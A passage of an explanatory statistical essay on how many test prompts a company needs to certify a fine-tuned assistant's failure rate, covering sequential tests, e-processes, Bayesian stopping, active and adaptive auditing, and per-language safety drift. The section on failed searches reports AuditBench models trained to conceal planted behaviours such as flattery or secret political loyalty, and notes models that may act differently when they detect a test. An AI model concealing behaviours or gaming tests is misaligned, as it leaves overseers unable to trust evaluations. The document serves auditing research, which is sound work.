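An extension is harmless if the company plans it in advance and makes the first stage stricter to compensate. For example, it could certify the model after 350 clean prompts or, if exactly one of the 350 fails, after another 164 clean ones. The total risk of wrongly certifying a model is then just under 5 percent. A model with a 0.1 percent failure rate passes 91 percent of the time and needs about 390 prompts on average. The same model passes the 473-prompt plan 92 percent of the time. Medical researchers call such plans group-sequential designs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) similarly notes that if developers must fix their classifier's settings before a zero-failure test, somebody has to define what happens if the classifier fails.

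### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a more flexible method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The company picks two failure rates, the 1 percent it wants to rule out and the 0.1 percent it hopes for, and after every prompt it calculates how much more probable the results so far would be at 0.1 percent than at 1 percent. A pass multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or 1.0091, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. After n prompts with k failures, the ratio is

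(0.999/0.99)^(n − k) × 0.1^k

The company certifies the model when the ratio reaches an evidence limit of 20. Every sequence of results that reaches the limit is at least 20 times as probable at a rate of 0.1 percent as at a rate of 1 percent. The probabilities of all those sequences add up to at most 1 at 0.1 percent, so they add up to at most 1/20 at 1 percent. The chance of false certification is therefore at most 5 percent, however often the company checks.

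Each pass multiplies the ratio by about 1.0091, so with no failures it reaches 20 after 332 prompts. Each failure divides the ratio by ten, which takes about 254 more passes to make up.

Wald's test also has a lower limit on the ratio, below which the company rejects the model. If that limit is 0.1, the same argument shows that the company will reject a model with a 0.1 percent failure rate at most 10 percent of the time.

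| Failures so far | Certify at prompt | Reject if the latest failure comes by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | not applicable |
| 1 | 587 | never |
| 2 | 842 | 256 |
| 3 | 1,098 | 511 |

With these limits, a model with a 0.1 percent failure rate passes about 96 percent of the time, and the test takes about 410 prompts on average. The 628-prompt plan passes 97 percent of such models, so Wald's test reaches nearly the same power with about a third fewer prompts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version of the test, for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees.

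That figure assumes that the trials are independent and the capability is truly absent, and the saving is an average. A model with a 0.1 percent failure rate fails at least once in its first 332 prompts 28 percent of the time, and the company then needs at least 587 prompts to certify it. The saving also depends on which test is used as the baseline. Even a model that never fails needs 332 prompts, 33 more than in the zero-failure test, because this test lets the company continue after a failure.

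### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

Wald's ratio can also be read as a gambler's money, which makes it easier to see what else the company could do. Suppose a bookmaker claims that the model fails on at least 1 percent of messages, and a bettor who doubts this starts with one dollar. Before each prompt, the bettor stakes some share s of the money on a pass. If the failure rate were exactly 1 percent, fair odds would be 99 to 1, so

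- a pass multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + s/99
- a failure multiplies it by 1 − s

The bettor breaks even on average if the failure rate is 1 percent and loses money on average if it is higher. If the bettor gets rich, that is evidence against the bookmaker's claim. The bettor's running total is an e-process, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the company checks it and whenever the test stops. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses the same form of bet against the claim that a language model is unsafe, and caps the size of each bet so that the bettor can't lose more than they have.

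The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a 1939 theorem by Jean Ville. Suppose the bookmaker's claim is true and the bettor quits on reaching 20 dollars. The game is then fair or unfavourable to the bettor, so their expected final amount is at most the one dollar they started with. If the chance of reaching 20 dollars were more than one in twenty, the expected amount would exceed one dollar, so it cannot be. In general, if the claim is true, the probability of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α.

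The 299-prompt test is equivalent to betting all the money on every prompt. Each pass multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so 1 dollar grows past 20 dollars at the 299th straight pass, but a single failure leaves the bettor with nothing. Wald's test of a 1 percent failure rate against 0.1 percent is equivalent to betting 90 percent of the money each time. Smaller bets leave more money after a failure but need more passes to reach 20 dollars.

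| Share staked | Passes needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures | Average prompts if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | impossible | impossible | may never certify |
| 90% | 332 | 586 | 840 | 445 |
| 75% | 397 | 581 | 765 | 490 |
| 50% | 595 | 733 | 870 | 690 |

The averages assume that the company keeps testing until the model passes. The best stake depends on the model's true failure rate. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the fastest-growing bet is the likelihood ratio between the true rate, p, and the claimed rate, p0, which here means staking 1 − p/p0. That is 90 percent for a model that fails on 0.1 percent of messages and 50 percent for one that fails on 0.5 percent. A 90 percent stake tends to lose money on any model with a failure rate above about 0.39 percent, so the company might never certify a model that fails on 0.5 percent of messages, half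 the rate it allows. With a 50 percent stake, certifying that model takes about 1,940 prompts on average, while the fixed test needed about 2,550 for a 90 percent chance of certifying it.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a similar example with coins. A bettor who expected 80 percent heads lost money on a coin that landed heads 55 percent of the time, even though the bookmaker was wrong to call the coin fair.

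The bettor must choose each stake before seeing the result. Another simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* tossed a fair coin up to 500 times and stopped if the evidence against fairness reached 20. A bet fixed in advance gave a false alarm 4.2 percent of the time. Refitting the alternative to the tosses already seen, and scoring it on those same tosses, raised the rate to 22.5 percent.

Fixing the model after a failure and restarting the count is also a problem in the betting picture, because it restores the bettor's money without any new evidence. Suppose the model fails on its 100th prompt. A bettor who stakes 90 percent has about 25 cents left, so restarting with a dollar multiplies the money by four. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier passes in the count, and to assume that the repair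 changed nothing. If the repair did help, the company will need more prompts because of this caution.

### Upper bounds that hold at every sample size

The exact upper bound from a fixed test is valid only at the sample size the company chose in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true rate at once with the stated probability, so the company can check the bound after every prompt and stop whenever it likes. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, present confidence sequences as a generalisation of Wald's test.

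To build one, the company imagines a bettor for each possible failure rate. Each bettor bets against the claim that the model fails at least that often, and the company rules out every rate whose bettor has reached 20 dollars. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses this construction for benchmark scores, with predictions from earlier models' results to guide the bets. If every bettor stakes 90 percent, the company's upper bound after 300 clean prompts is 1.10 percent, compared with 0.99 percent in the fixed test. After one failure in 300, it is 1.95 percent, compared with 1.57 percent.

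The choice of method matters far more here than in a fixed test. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples repeated answers to a prompt and stops once a confidence sequence for the violation rate lies entirely above or below the permitted level. The formula for the sequence's width depends only on the number of answers, not on how many are violations. Applied to the company's prompts, the method would require about 32,000 answers with no violations to bring the upper bound down to 1 percent. It is valid, but it needs this many because the formula allows for as much variation as a coin toss, while the results of a model that rarely fails hardly vary.

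The company doesn't know the true failure rate, so it can't choose the ideal stake. It can divide the starting dollar equally among bettors who stake 100, 90 and 50 percent, and add up their money. Certification then takes 345 prompts if none fail, or 676 passes after one early failure, and this method can still certify a model that fails on 0.5 percent of messages. Alternatively, a single bettor can estimate the failure rate from earlier prompts and adjust the next stake. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops several such strategies and finds that they give much narrower intervals than older methods, even in small samples.

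None of this corrects for near-duplicate prompts. The bets are fair only if a model at the threshold still has a 1 percent chance of failing on the next prompt, whatever has happened so far, and variants of one template break this condition. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) shows that correlated samples can make an anytime-valid certificate pass too many models whose population rate is not good enough. The company should draw unrelated prompts here too, or place one bet per template.

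### Rejecting is cheaper than certifying

A team can always stop early to reject a model, because doing so cannot increase the risk of false certification. In the zero-failure test, the first failure settles the result, so the team can stop there and save the remaining prompts. The table shows how many prompts the test uses on average when it is stopped this way.

| True failure rate | Average prompts used, out of 299 |
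|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 2% | 50 |
| 1% | 95 |
| 0.1% | 259 |

If fine-tuning has badly damaged the model, the company will probably know within an hour. It may still want to read more answers to learn what kinds of failure occur, but it no longer needs them to make the decision.

Certification has no such shortcut. Suppose a sequential rule certified a model after 200 prompts without a failure. A model with a 1 percent failure rate passes 200 prompts in a row 13 percent of the time, so the rule would have at least a 13 percent risk of false certification, whatever it did after a failure. At a confidence level of 95 percent, the same argument rules out every number below 299. In general, any stopping rule that uses only passes and failures needs at least about 3/p0 prompts to certify a model at that level.

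Extra knowledge about the system can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines random testing of conventional software with automated proofs. In one example, a proof covers 99.4 percent of expected inputs, so the tool samples only from the remaining 0.6 percent. On programs where failures were rare and confined to a few regions, this took up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. The company has no comparable way to prove that its assistant handles every refund request safely.

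A test that can be stopped at any moment also has less power than a fixed one. When the reading app in the simulation by Patra and Jha had a small real benefit, an e-process detected it in 17 to 21 percent of trials by the time each group had 200 pupils, depending on how the researchers set the bets. A fixed test designed for 200 pupils detected it in 52 percent.

A team that commits to a maximum number of prompts can certify the model with fewer clean ones. Ville's inequality covers tests of unlimited length, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how a fixed maximum allows a lower evidence limit. If the company promises to stop by 600 prompts, it can lower the limit from 20 to 18.15 and certify after 321 clean prompts instead of 332, but it can't extend the test past 600.

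A planned extension, such as the 350-prompt design, seems better for most fine-tuning teams, which label a few hundred answers in one or two sittings. An e-process suits a company that labels some live traffic every day and doesn't know when it will have to decide.

### Whether Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule

Many Bayesians don't think stopping early or extending a test is a problem. Suppose the company has one failure in 473 prompts. If p is the model's failure rate, the probability of that sequence is p × (1 − p)^472 whether the company planned 473 prompts from the start or extended a failed test, so Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior in both cases. These Bayesians see no reason why the company's intentions should affect what the data show about the model.

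*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) retells a story by the statistician John Pratt that makes the same point. An engineer measures some voltages. A statistician learns that the meter could not have shown readings above 100 volts and insists on a new analysis, although no reading reached that limit. The engineer objects that the statistician will be asking about the oscilloscope next.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe and repeat a simulation by Jeffrey Rouder. He generated half of the data sets with no effect and half with an effect drawn from the prior, and stopped each run when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among runs that ended at any given odds, the two hypotheses were true in about that proportion, so stopping early had not distorted the odds.

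The same would hold for the company if half of all fine-tuned models failed on 1 percent of messages and the other half on 0.1 percent. Among the models that reached odds of 20 to 1, about 20 would be good for every bad one, regardless of when the company stopped testing. However, this calibration is an average over the prior. De Heide and Grünwald argue that people can fully ignore the stopping rule only if their prior reflects beliefs they would bet on. Most people use a default prior for convenience, so the odds may mean little for the particular model they are testing.

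Suppose the company starts with a uniform prior and stops as soon as the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 1 percent reaches 95 percent. It would stop after 298 prompts with no failures, 472 with one, 627 with two or 772 with three. Each number is one less than in the corresponding fixed plan, so the company is in effect extending its test after every failure. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent has a 10.8 percent chance of passing by prompt 772.

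Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, found the same equivalence in simulated comparisons of two versions of a product. With a flat prior, stopping when the posterior probability of an improvement passed 95 percent gave false positives 30.3 percent of the time, the same rate as checking an ordinary significance test after every observation. They note that several commercial testing platforms offer this kind of analysis by default.

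Their remedy is also Bayesian. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. Schultzberg and Frånberg stopped when the Bayes factor against "no effect" reached 20, and false positives fell to between 1.6 and 1.9 percent. If there is no effect, this Bayes factor behaves like a bettor's money in a fair game, so Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to 5 percent. The prior affects how quickly the test finishes but not this limit.

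This works because "no effect" is a single value. The company is testing the claim that the failure rate is at least 1 percent, which covers every rate up to 100 percent. A uniform prior gives all those rates equal weight, so the claim implies a great many failures and a few passes are enough to discredit it. The Bayes factor reaches 20 after only 18 clean prompts, which a model with a 1 percent failure rate passes 83 percent of the time. The company can avoid this by comparing its hoped-for rates with exactly 1 percent, the hardest unacceptable rate to rule out. The risk of a false alarm also depends on the evidence limit. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) repeats the argument that stopping early does not distort Bayes factors, but also cites simulations by John Kruschke in which they gave false alarms just over 20 percent of the time. With a single-valued hypothesis and a proper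 prior, a rate that high is possible only if the limit is below 5.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a Bayesian tool that stops testing a language model once the credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is narrow enough. Pilditch justifies the approach with the likelihood argument. In nine experiments with about 200 questions, each asked ten times, the tool would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the planned answers. For yes-or-no scores, the range was 59 to 84 percent. Stopping early would have changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

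These results are good for measuring a score, but they are too imprecise for the company's 1 percent threshold. The experiments stopped when the interval was less than 5 percentage points wide. With a simple uniform prior in place of Pilditch's more complex model, reaching that width takes 68 clean prompts, and the interval still extends to almost 5 percent. Pilditch includes a safeguard for rare events, which treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1 percent. In the simplified calculation, this raises the number of clean prompts to 348. None of the nine experiments had a rate low enough to trigger the safeguard, although Pilditch tested it separately.

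Pilditch reports a simulation in which intervals with a nominal level of 94 percent contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time. Pilditch says the tool guarantees interval width but not how often the interval contains the true value.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. In the earlier release decision, the company believed there was a 20 percent chance of a bad model and needed 178 clean prompts. If it trusts those numbers, it can stop at the 178th, even if it had planned 300. But a model with a 1 percent failure rate passes 178 prompts 17 percent of the time, and a customer who doesn't share the company's beliefs has no reason to accept that risk. Wald's test at a limit of 20 can satisfy both. The company can multiply its prior odds by the test's likelihood ratio, and the customer knows there is at most a 5 percent chance of certifying a bad model, regardless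 of anyone's prior.

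## Choosing the next example from earlier results

Earlier results can guide which prompt to try next as well as when to stop. If the assistant has just revealed a customer's address in a refund email, asking for another refund email looks more useful than sending a random message.

A team might use earlier results to choose the next prompt either to estimate the average failure rate or to find the worst failures. The first approach, active estimation, favours the prompts that are most informative about the average. It works only if the team knows how likely each prompt was to be picked and corrects for this. The second, adaptive search, produces results that cannot be turned into an average. *CART* (2026), which describes an adaptive red-teaming method, warns that the share of tests in each category shows where the search focused rather than how common that category is in real use.

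### Reweighting a sample that favours risky prompts

Suppose the company has logged 10,000 customer messages with the model's answers. In 1,000 of them, the customer mentions another person's account, and the company suspects that most failures are in this group. It draws 300 messages, allowing repeats. Each draw has a two-thirds chance of coming from those 1,000 messages and a one-third chance of coming from the other 9,000.

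Let q be the probability that a draw picks a particular message, N the number of messages in the pool, and M the number of draws. The inverse-probability estimate of the failure rate is

(1/M) × Σ (over the failures drawn) 1/(N × q)

In a random sample, q is 1/N and every failure counts as one. Here a failure counts as 0.15 on a suspicious message and 2.7 on any other. If the company finds 12 failures in 300 sampled messages, all on suspicious ones, the raw failure rate is 4 percent but the estimated rate is 12 × 0.15/300, or 0.6 percent.

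When failures are rare, a single failure with the large weight of 2.7 can shift the estimate a lot. Suppose the model fails on 60 of the suspicious messages and on nine of the others, so the true rate is 0.69 percent. About 90 percent of the time, the 300 draws include none of those nine, and the estimate is around 0.6 percent. Each one drawn adds 0.9 percentage points. The nine failures are 13 percent of the total but contribute almost three quarters of the variance. The plan still has only about half the variance of random sampling, because the company's suspicion was largely right. If the 69 failures were spread evenly over all messages, the plan would have about 2.5 times the variance of random sampling.

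Favouring some prompts also can't shorten a clean certification test, because making some messages more likely to be drawn makes others less likely, and the failures may be among those others. These draws under-represent the other 9,000 messages by a factor of 2.7, so, as with the under-represented language earlier, the company would need more clean draws, 808 instead of 299.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) choose examples with the help of a second model, the surrogate. They show it a few labelled examples and use its predictions to guess where the tested model is likely to be wrong. On four text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels, the estimation error was typically 32 percent lower than with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a model with 70 billion. The method did badly in one case,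 which Berrada and colleagues traced to many wrong labels in the data set. They also provide an interval for the size of the estimation error, but the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true error only 88 percent of the time.

Some active methods do not use the weights. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) examined one that sorts examples into groups, estimates each group's accuracy from a prior and the labels, and averages the estimates. With 20 labeled examples, its typical error in estimating an image classifier's accuracy was 8.9 percentage points, against 9.8 for random sampling. With 80, random sampling's error fell to 5.0 points but the active method's fell only to 7.4, because much of it was a bias that more labels had not removed.

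### How CELEUS combines a surrogate with early stopping

*CELEUS* (2026) adds a guarantee that holds whenever the team stops. Before testing, a surrogate gives every prompt in the pool a score between 0 and 1, which serves as a guess at the label. In each round the method picks one prompt, gets its true label, and computes

signal = (earlier failures + scores of prompts unlabelled before this round)/N + (new label − its score)/(N × q)

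The first part fills in the missing labels with guesses. The second part corrects those guesses using the newly labeled prompt.

Suppose the company has labelled 99 of its 10,000 messages and found one failure, and the scores of the other 9,901 add up to 99. The first part of the signal is then (1 + 99)/10,000, or 1 percent. The method next picks a message with a score of 0.2, which had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being picked. If the answer is acceptable, the correction is −0.2/5, or −4 percentage points, and the signal is −3 percent. If it is a failure, the signal is 17 percent. A single signal is very noisy, but its average over all the messages the method could have picked is exactly the pool's failure rate, however bad the surrogate is.

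The signal varies least when the method picks each prompt with a probability proportional to the gap between its true label and its score. Nobody knows that gap in advance, so CELEUS uses a substitute. For classification tasks, the substitute depends partly on whether the surrogate and the tested model give different answers. CELEUS spreads 40 percent of the probability evenly over the remaining prompts and distributes the other 60 percent according to the substitute. The even share keeps any correction from counting more than 2.5 times as much as it would under random sampling. The method needed more labels when the even share was much smaller.

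Because the signal has the right average given everything seen so far, bets on it are fair. CELEUS can therefore build a confidence sequence from e-processes, as in the previous section. This requires the team to fix the scores before testing and to use the actual selection probabilities in the weights. With a poor surrogate, the team then needs more labels, but the interval stays valid. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, regroups the prompts as labels arrive but does not account for this in its intervals. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, its nominal 95 percent intervals missed the true value 16.1 percent of the time at stopping, compared with 2.1 percent for CELEUS.

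The table shows the median number of labels needed for an interval 5 percentage points wide. The first two methods pick prompts at random.

| Task | Standard e-process | CELEUS without a surrogate | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News, news topics | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

CELEUS needed 54 to 62 percent fewer labels than the standard e-process. Most of that saving remained without a surrogate, so it came from a better calculation rather than from choosing prompts. All three methods also need many more labels than a fixed-size sample because they allow stopping at any time. A fixed random sample of about 1,540 examples gives an ordinary 95 percent interval no more than 5 points wide, whatever the true rate.

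The experiment closest to a safety test measured the toxicity of free-text answers to 99,442 prompts. The average score was 4.7 percent. CELEUS reached a 5-point interval after a median of 529 evaluations, compared with 745.5 for the standard e-process. The researchers chose the even share for this experiment after trying five values on the same prompts, which they acknowledge may favour CELEUS. As with Pilditch's tool, the interval is too wide for a 1 percent threshold.

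For the company there is a further obstacle. CELEUS first estimates the average over a fixed pool, which is also the target in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026). To extend the result to future messages, it widens the interval on each side by

√(ln(2/0.025) / (2N))

For a pool of 10,000 messages, this correction is 1.5 percentage points, so the company could label the entire pool, find no failures, and still not certify the model at 1 percent. The exact bound for 10,000 clean random prompts is 0.03 percent. The correction allows for results as variable as coin tosses, as does the confidence sequence that needed about 32,000 clean answers. Active estimation works better for measuring a fairly high failure rate, for example on attacks, when the pool is large and labels are expensive.

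### Testing a claim about the worst group

An adaptive search needs a testable claim. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) sets up two opposing claims. The auditor is the person or program that chooses the prompts.

- *The robustness claim* is that every subgroup above a minimum size meets a required accuracy.
- *The discovery claim* is that, by example m at the latest, the auditor will be sampling only from subgroups below the required accuracy, and will continue to do so.

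In each round, the auditor uses earlier results to pick a subgroup, draws a random example from it, and scores the answer. Two bettors start with a dollar each. One bets against the robustness claim by predicting more wrong answers than it allows. If the claim requires 85 percent accuracy and this bettor predicts 50 percent, a wrong answer multiplies the bettor's money by 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, and a right one by 0.5/0.85, or 0.59. If every subgroup meets the requirement, the chance that the bettor ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 percent, however the auditor picks subgroups. The bettor passes 20 dollars if the first three answers are wrong.

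The other bettor bets against the discovery claim and may start only at example m. A bet on 95 percent accuracy multiplies the bettor's money by 1.12 for each right answer and by 0.33 for each wrong one. The bettor needs at least 27 right answers to reach 20 dollars, so with m set to 40, the model can pass at example 66 at the earliest. The test stops when either bettor reaches 20 dollars. It needs no correction for testing two claims, because they can't both be true.

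Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can pass a model before example m. Suppose some method passed a good model before then more than 5 percent of the time. In a second case, the auditor samples the same subgroups before example m but only bad ones from example m onwards, so the discovery claim is true. The data before example m look the same in both cases, so the method would also pass the model more than 5 percent of the time in the second case, which breaks its guarantee. The auditor may always find bad subgroups later, so the team has to decide in advance how long to search.

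Zhou and colleagues suggest setting m to the number of attempts a typical user might make, or higher when the stakes are high. In their simulations, m values of 10, 40 and 70 gave similar comparisons between methods.

An auditor may also need time to learn where the model is weak, and a bettor who loses money during that time has little left to bet once the auditor finds the weakness. One version of the test therefore splits the starting dollar among bettors who start betting at different examples. It also uses earlier results to adjust the predicted accuracy.

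The robustness claim is much stronger if "every subgroup" includes arbitrary sets of messages. Suppose the assistant always fails on ten of a day's 10,000 messages and never on the rest. Those ten and any 490 others form a subgroup with 5 percent of the traffic and a 2 percent failure rate. The company should limit the claim to groups it can describe without knowing the answers, such as languages and topics.

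### Finding a bad group in a few dozen examples

Zhou and colleagues first used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. They required 85 percent accuracy and set the minimum subgroup size at 5 percent. They set accuracy in chemistry, which has 187 of the questions, to one of four levels and kept accuracy in the other subjects at or above the requirement.

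| Simulated problem | Accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large | 25% to 40% |
| Medium | 50% to 75% |
| Small | 60% to 77% |
| None | 92% to 96% |

Each setting was run 100 times with up to 250 examples. An auditor that knew where the problem was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 examples. Without that knowledge, an auditor that learned from each answer did best with the adjustable, staggered bets. Auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models with a bad group. Those passes were statistically correct because these auditors were not going to find the problem.

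The other main experiment used a language model that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from hospital notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model's labels matched theirs 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent of the time on whether a patient was a high priority. The average was above the required accuracy of 83 percent, but 11 of the 28 categories were below it. In 40 repetitions of up to 400 examples each, the learning auditor chose examples mainly from the weak categories, even though it had no information about which category an example belonged to. The adjustable, staggered bets again detected the problem most often, except for an auditor that was given some of the weak categories in advance.

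Both experiments allowed error rates of 15 percent or more, and the quick results came from groups with much higher rates. At the company's threshold of 1 percent, an auditor who samples only from the right group and makes the best possible bets needs roughly 20 examples to expose a failure rate of 10 percent and roughly 770 to expose one of 2 percent. Passing takes many more examples than in the experiments, because even the boldest bettor needs 299 clean answers from example m onwards. With m set to 40, the company needs at least 338 examples.

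### A search that finds nothing

Both claims can be false at once. If the assistant leaks addresses in Portuguese and the auditor never tries Portuguese, the robustness claim is false because a bad group exists, and the discovery claim is false because this auditor won't find it. The model then passes largely because of where the auditor looked. Zhou and colleagues prove that the claims become exact opposites as m grows, but only for an auditor certain to end up in a bad group whenever one exists. When the simulated model had no bad group, better auditors took longer to pass it because they kept finding its weakest areas, so a poor auditor can make testing look efficient.

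If the auditor writes the prompts or has a model generate them, the conclusion covers only prompts of those kinds. Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) warns that a long fuzzing campaign that finds no vulnerability does not show that none exists. It proposes estimating the chance that the next input will reveal something new.

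Kaur shows how to quantify the evidence from a failed search. Suppose a red-team campaign finds a serious failure in 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of random prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 percent, the company would need 437 random prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much. But if the campaign also finds a serious failure in 85 percent of acceptable models, finding nothing divides the odds by only 1.5, and five such campaigns together reduce the odds less than one of the first kind. Interpreting a failed attack therefore requires knowing how often the attack succeeds on acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

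This also explains why Kaur counts a hundred linked probes as one trial. The 90 percent describes the whole campaign. An expert who misjudges the model at the start may spend all hundred probes on the same wrong idea, and they can all fail for that reason. Dividing the odds by 9 for every probe would then lead to near-certainty that the model is safe on the basis of one mistake.

To measure the two success rates, the company needs models whose condition it already knows. It could train one copy of the assistant to leak customer data and give the red team both versions without saying which is which. A few campaigns provide only a rough measure. If ten independent campaigns all catch the leaky copy and ten more raise no alarm on the sound one, the 95 percent bounds still allow a detection rate as low as 74 percent and a false alarm rate as high as 26 percent. At those rates, a campaign that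 finds nothing divides the odds that the model is leaky by only 2.9. The result would be even weaker if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated auditor on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave each version one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained it not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of investigations with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. Even if such an agent never raised a false alarm, an unsuccessful investigation would divide the odds that a model had a planted behaviour by only 1.6 with chat and 2.4 with the best tool.

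Results varied widely around these averages. With chat alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. The best tool found more than 80 percent of behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. A red team that easily catches a deliberately planted leak may therefore miss one that fine-tuning caused by accident.

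The planted failure also needs checking, because missing a behaviour that barely occurs is not the auditor's fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven qualified, by showing their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

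## Failure rates in subgroups

An adaptive search looks for weak groups that nobody has listed in advance. The company already has a list, its five languages, so it can sample each language and count the failures separately. A single test of all its traffic reveals little about the less common languages.

Suppose the assistant fails on 10 percent of messages in a language with 5 percent of the traffic, and never fails in the other four languages. Its overall failure rate is then 0.5 percent, which meets the 1 percent threshold. It has a 22 percent chance of passing a test of 300 random prompts, the same as a model that fails on 0.5 percent of messages in every language. The company cannot tell from the overall count whether failures are spread across all its customers or concentrated in one small group.

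### How unevenly harmless training changes safety

In the nine-language experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, training on the same harmless examples could make a model safer in one language and less safe in another. They tested their models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, which they translated into the other eight languages with corrections by native speakers. The table shows how often two of the models complied with the requests before and after training.

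| Model and training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2% to 72.0% | 17.7% to 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2% to 76.8% | 16.6% to 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5% to 49.5% | 13.2% to 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5% to 50.5% | 23.0% to 13.7% |

Hindi training made Llama comply with more requests in English and fewer in Hindi. A team that re-checked this model only in Hindi would have seen an improvement. With a weaker LoRA setting, compliance in Hindi rose slightly instead, to 25.3 percent.

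It is also hard to predict in which language compliance will rise most. For these two models, compliance in the training language tended to rise more when that language had more text online (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84), contrary to what one might expect. The other four models showed no significant pattern. The risk also extends to languages outside the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues found rises of 8 to 12 points in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese after training on English, Korean and Chinese, although those figures come from the automatic guard alone.

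Most of the models Hawkins and colleagues tested were much smaller than the company's. They also ran a few larger ones with the weaker LoRA setting. Llama-3.1-8B complied with more English requests after training in either English or Hindi, and the rise was larger after English training.

Some of the differences between languages may come from the measurement. Hawkins and colleagues translated non-English answers back into English before an automatic judge read them. In samples of 100 answers, the translation kept the meaning of 99 percent of the Hindi answers but only 74 percent of the Irish and Tagalog ones. Hawkins and colleagues expect this to matter little, because a poor translation usually still shows whether the model complied. Even so, translation errors are another reason to measure a judge's error rates separately in each language. The grouped version of the method by Shen and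 colleagues can take these separate rates into account.

### Dividing 300 prompts among five languages

Stratified sampling draws a separate random sample from each part of the population, called a stratum. If stratum h has a share w_h of the traffic and an observed failure rate p̂_h among n_h prompts, the estimate of the overall failure rate and its variance are

p̂ = Σ w_h × p̂_h

Var(p̂) = Σ w_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

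For a fixed number of prompts, the variance is smallest when

n_h is proportional to w_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

This is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It gives more prompts to strata that are large or whose results vary a lot. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) also gives a version for strata with different labelling costs, which divides each n_h by the square root of that stratum's cost per label.

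In the earlier example, an assistant fails on 10 percent of messages in one of the smallest languages and on 0.4 percent elsewhere. Neyman allocation gives that language 60 of the 300 prompts instead of its proportional 15, which lowers the standard error of the overall estimate from 0.53 points to 0.43. But the company would have to know which language had the higher failure rate. If it gave the 60 prompts to the other small language, the standard error would be about 0.57 points, worse than with proportional allocation.

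A pilot test could guide the choice, but a language with no failures in its pilot has an estimated variance of zero, so the formula would give it no more prompts. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found similar problems when they simulated sampling from data sets that already had complete human labels. When they grouped answers by an automatic judge's score, unequal allocation reduced the error in some data sets but increased it in others, where the judge was confident but the human labels still varied. A cautious adjustment based on a pilot improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but ordinary 95 percent intervals then contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation.

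Proportional allocation does not lower the company's overall upper bound after a clean test, however. With n prompts split in proportion to traffic, the model passes all of them with probability

Π (1 − p_h)^(n × w_h) = [Π (1 − p_h)^(w_h)]^n

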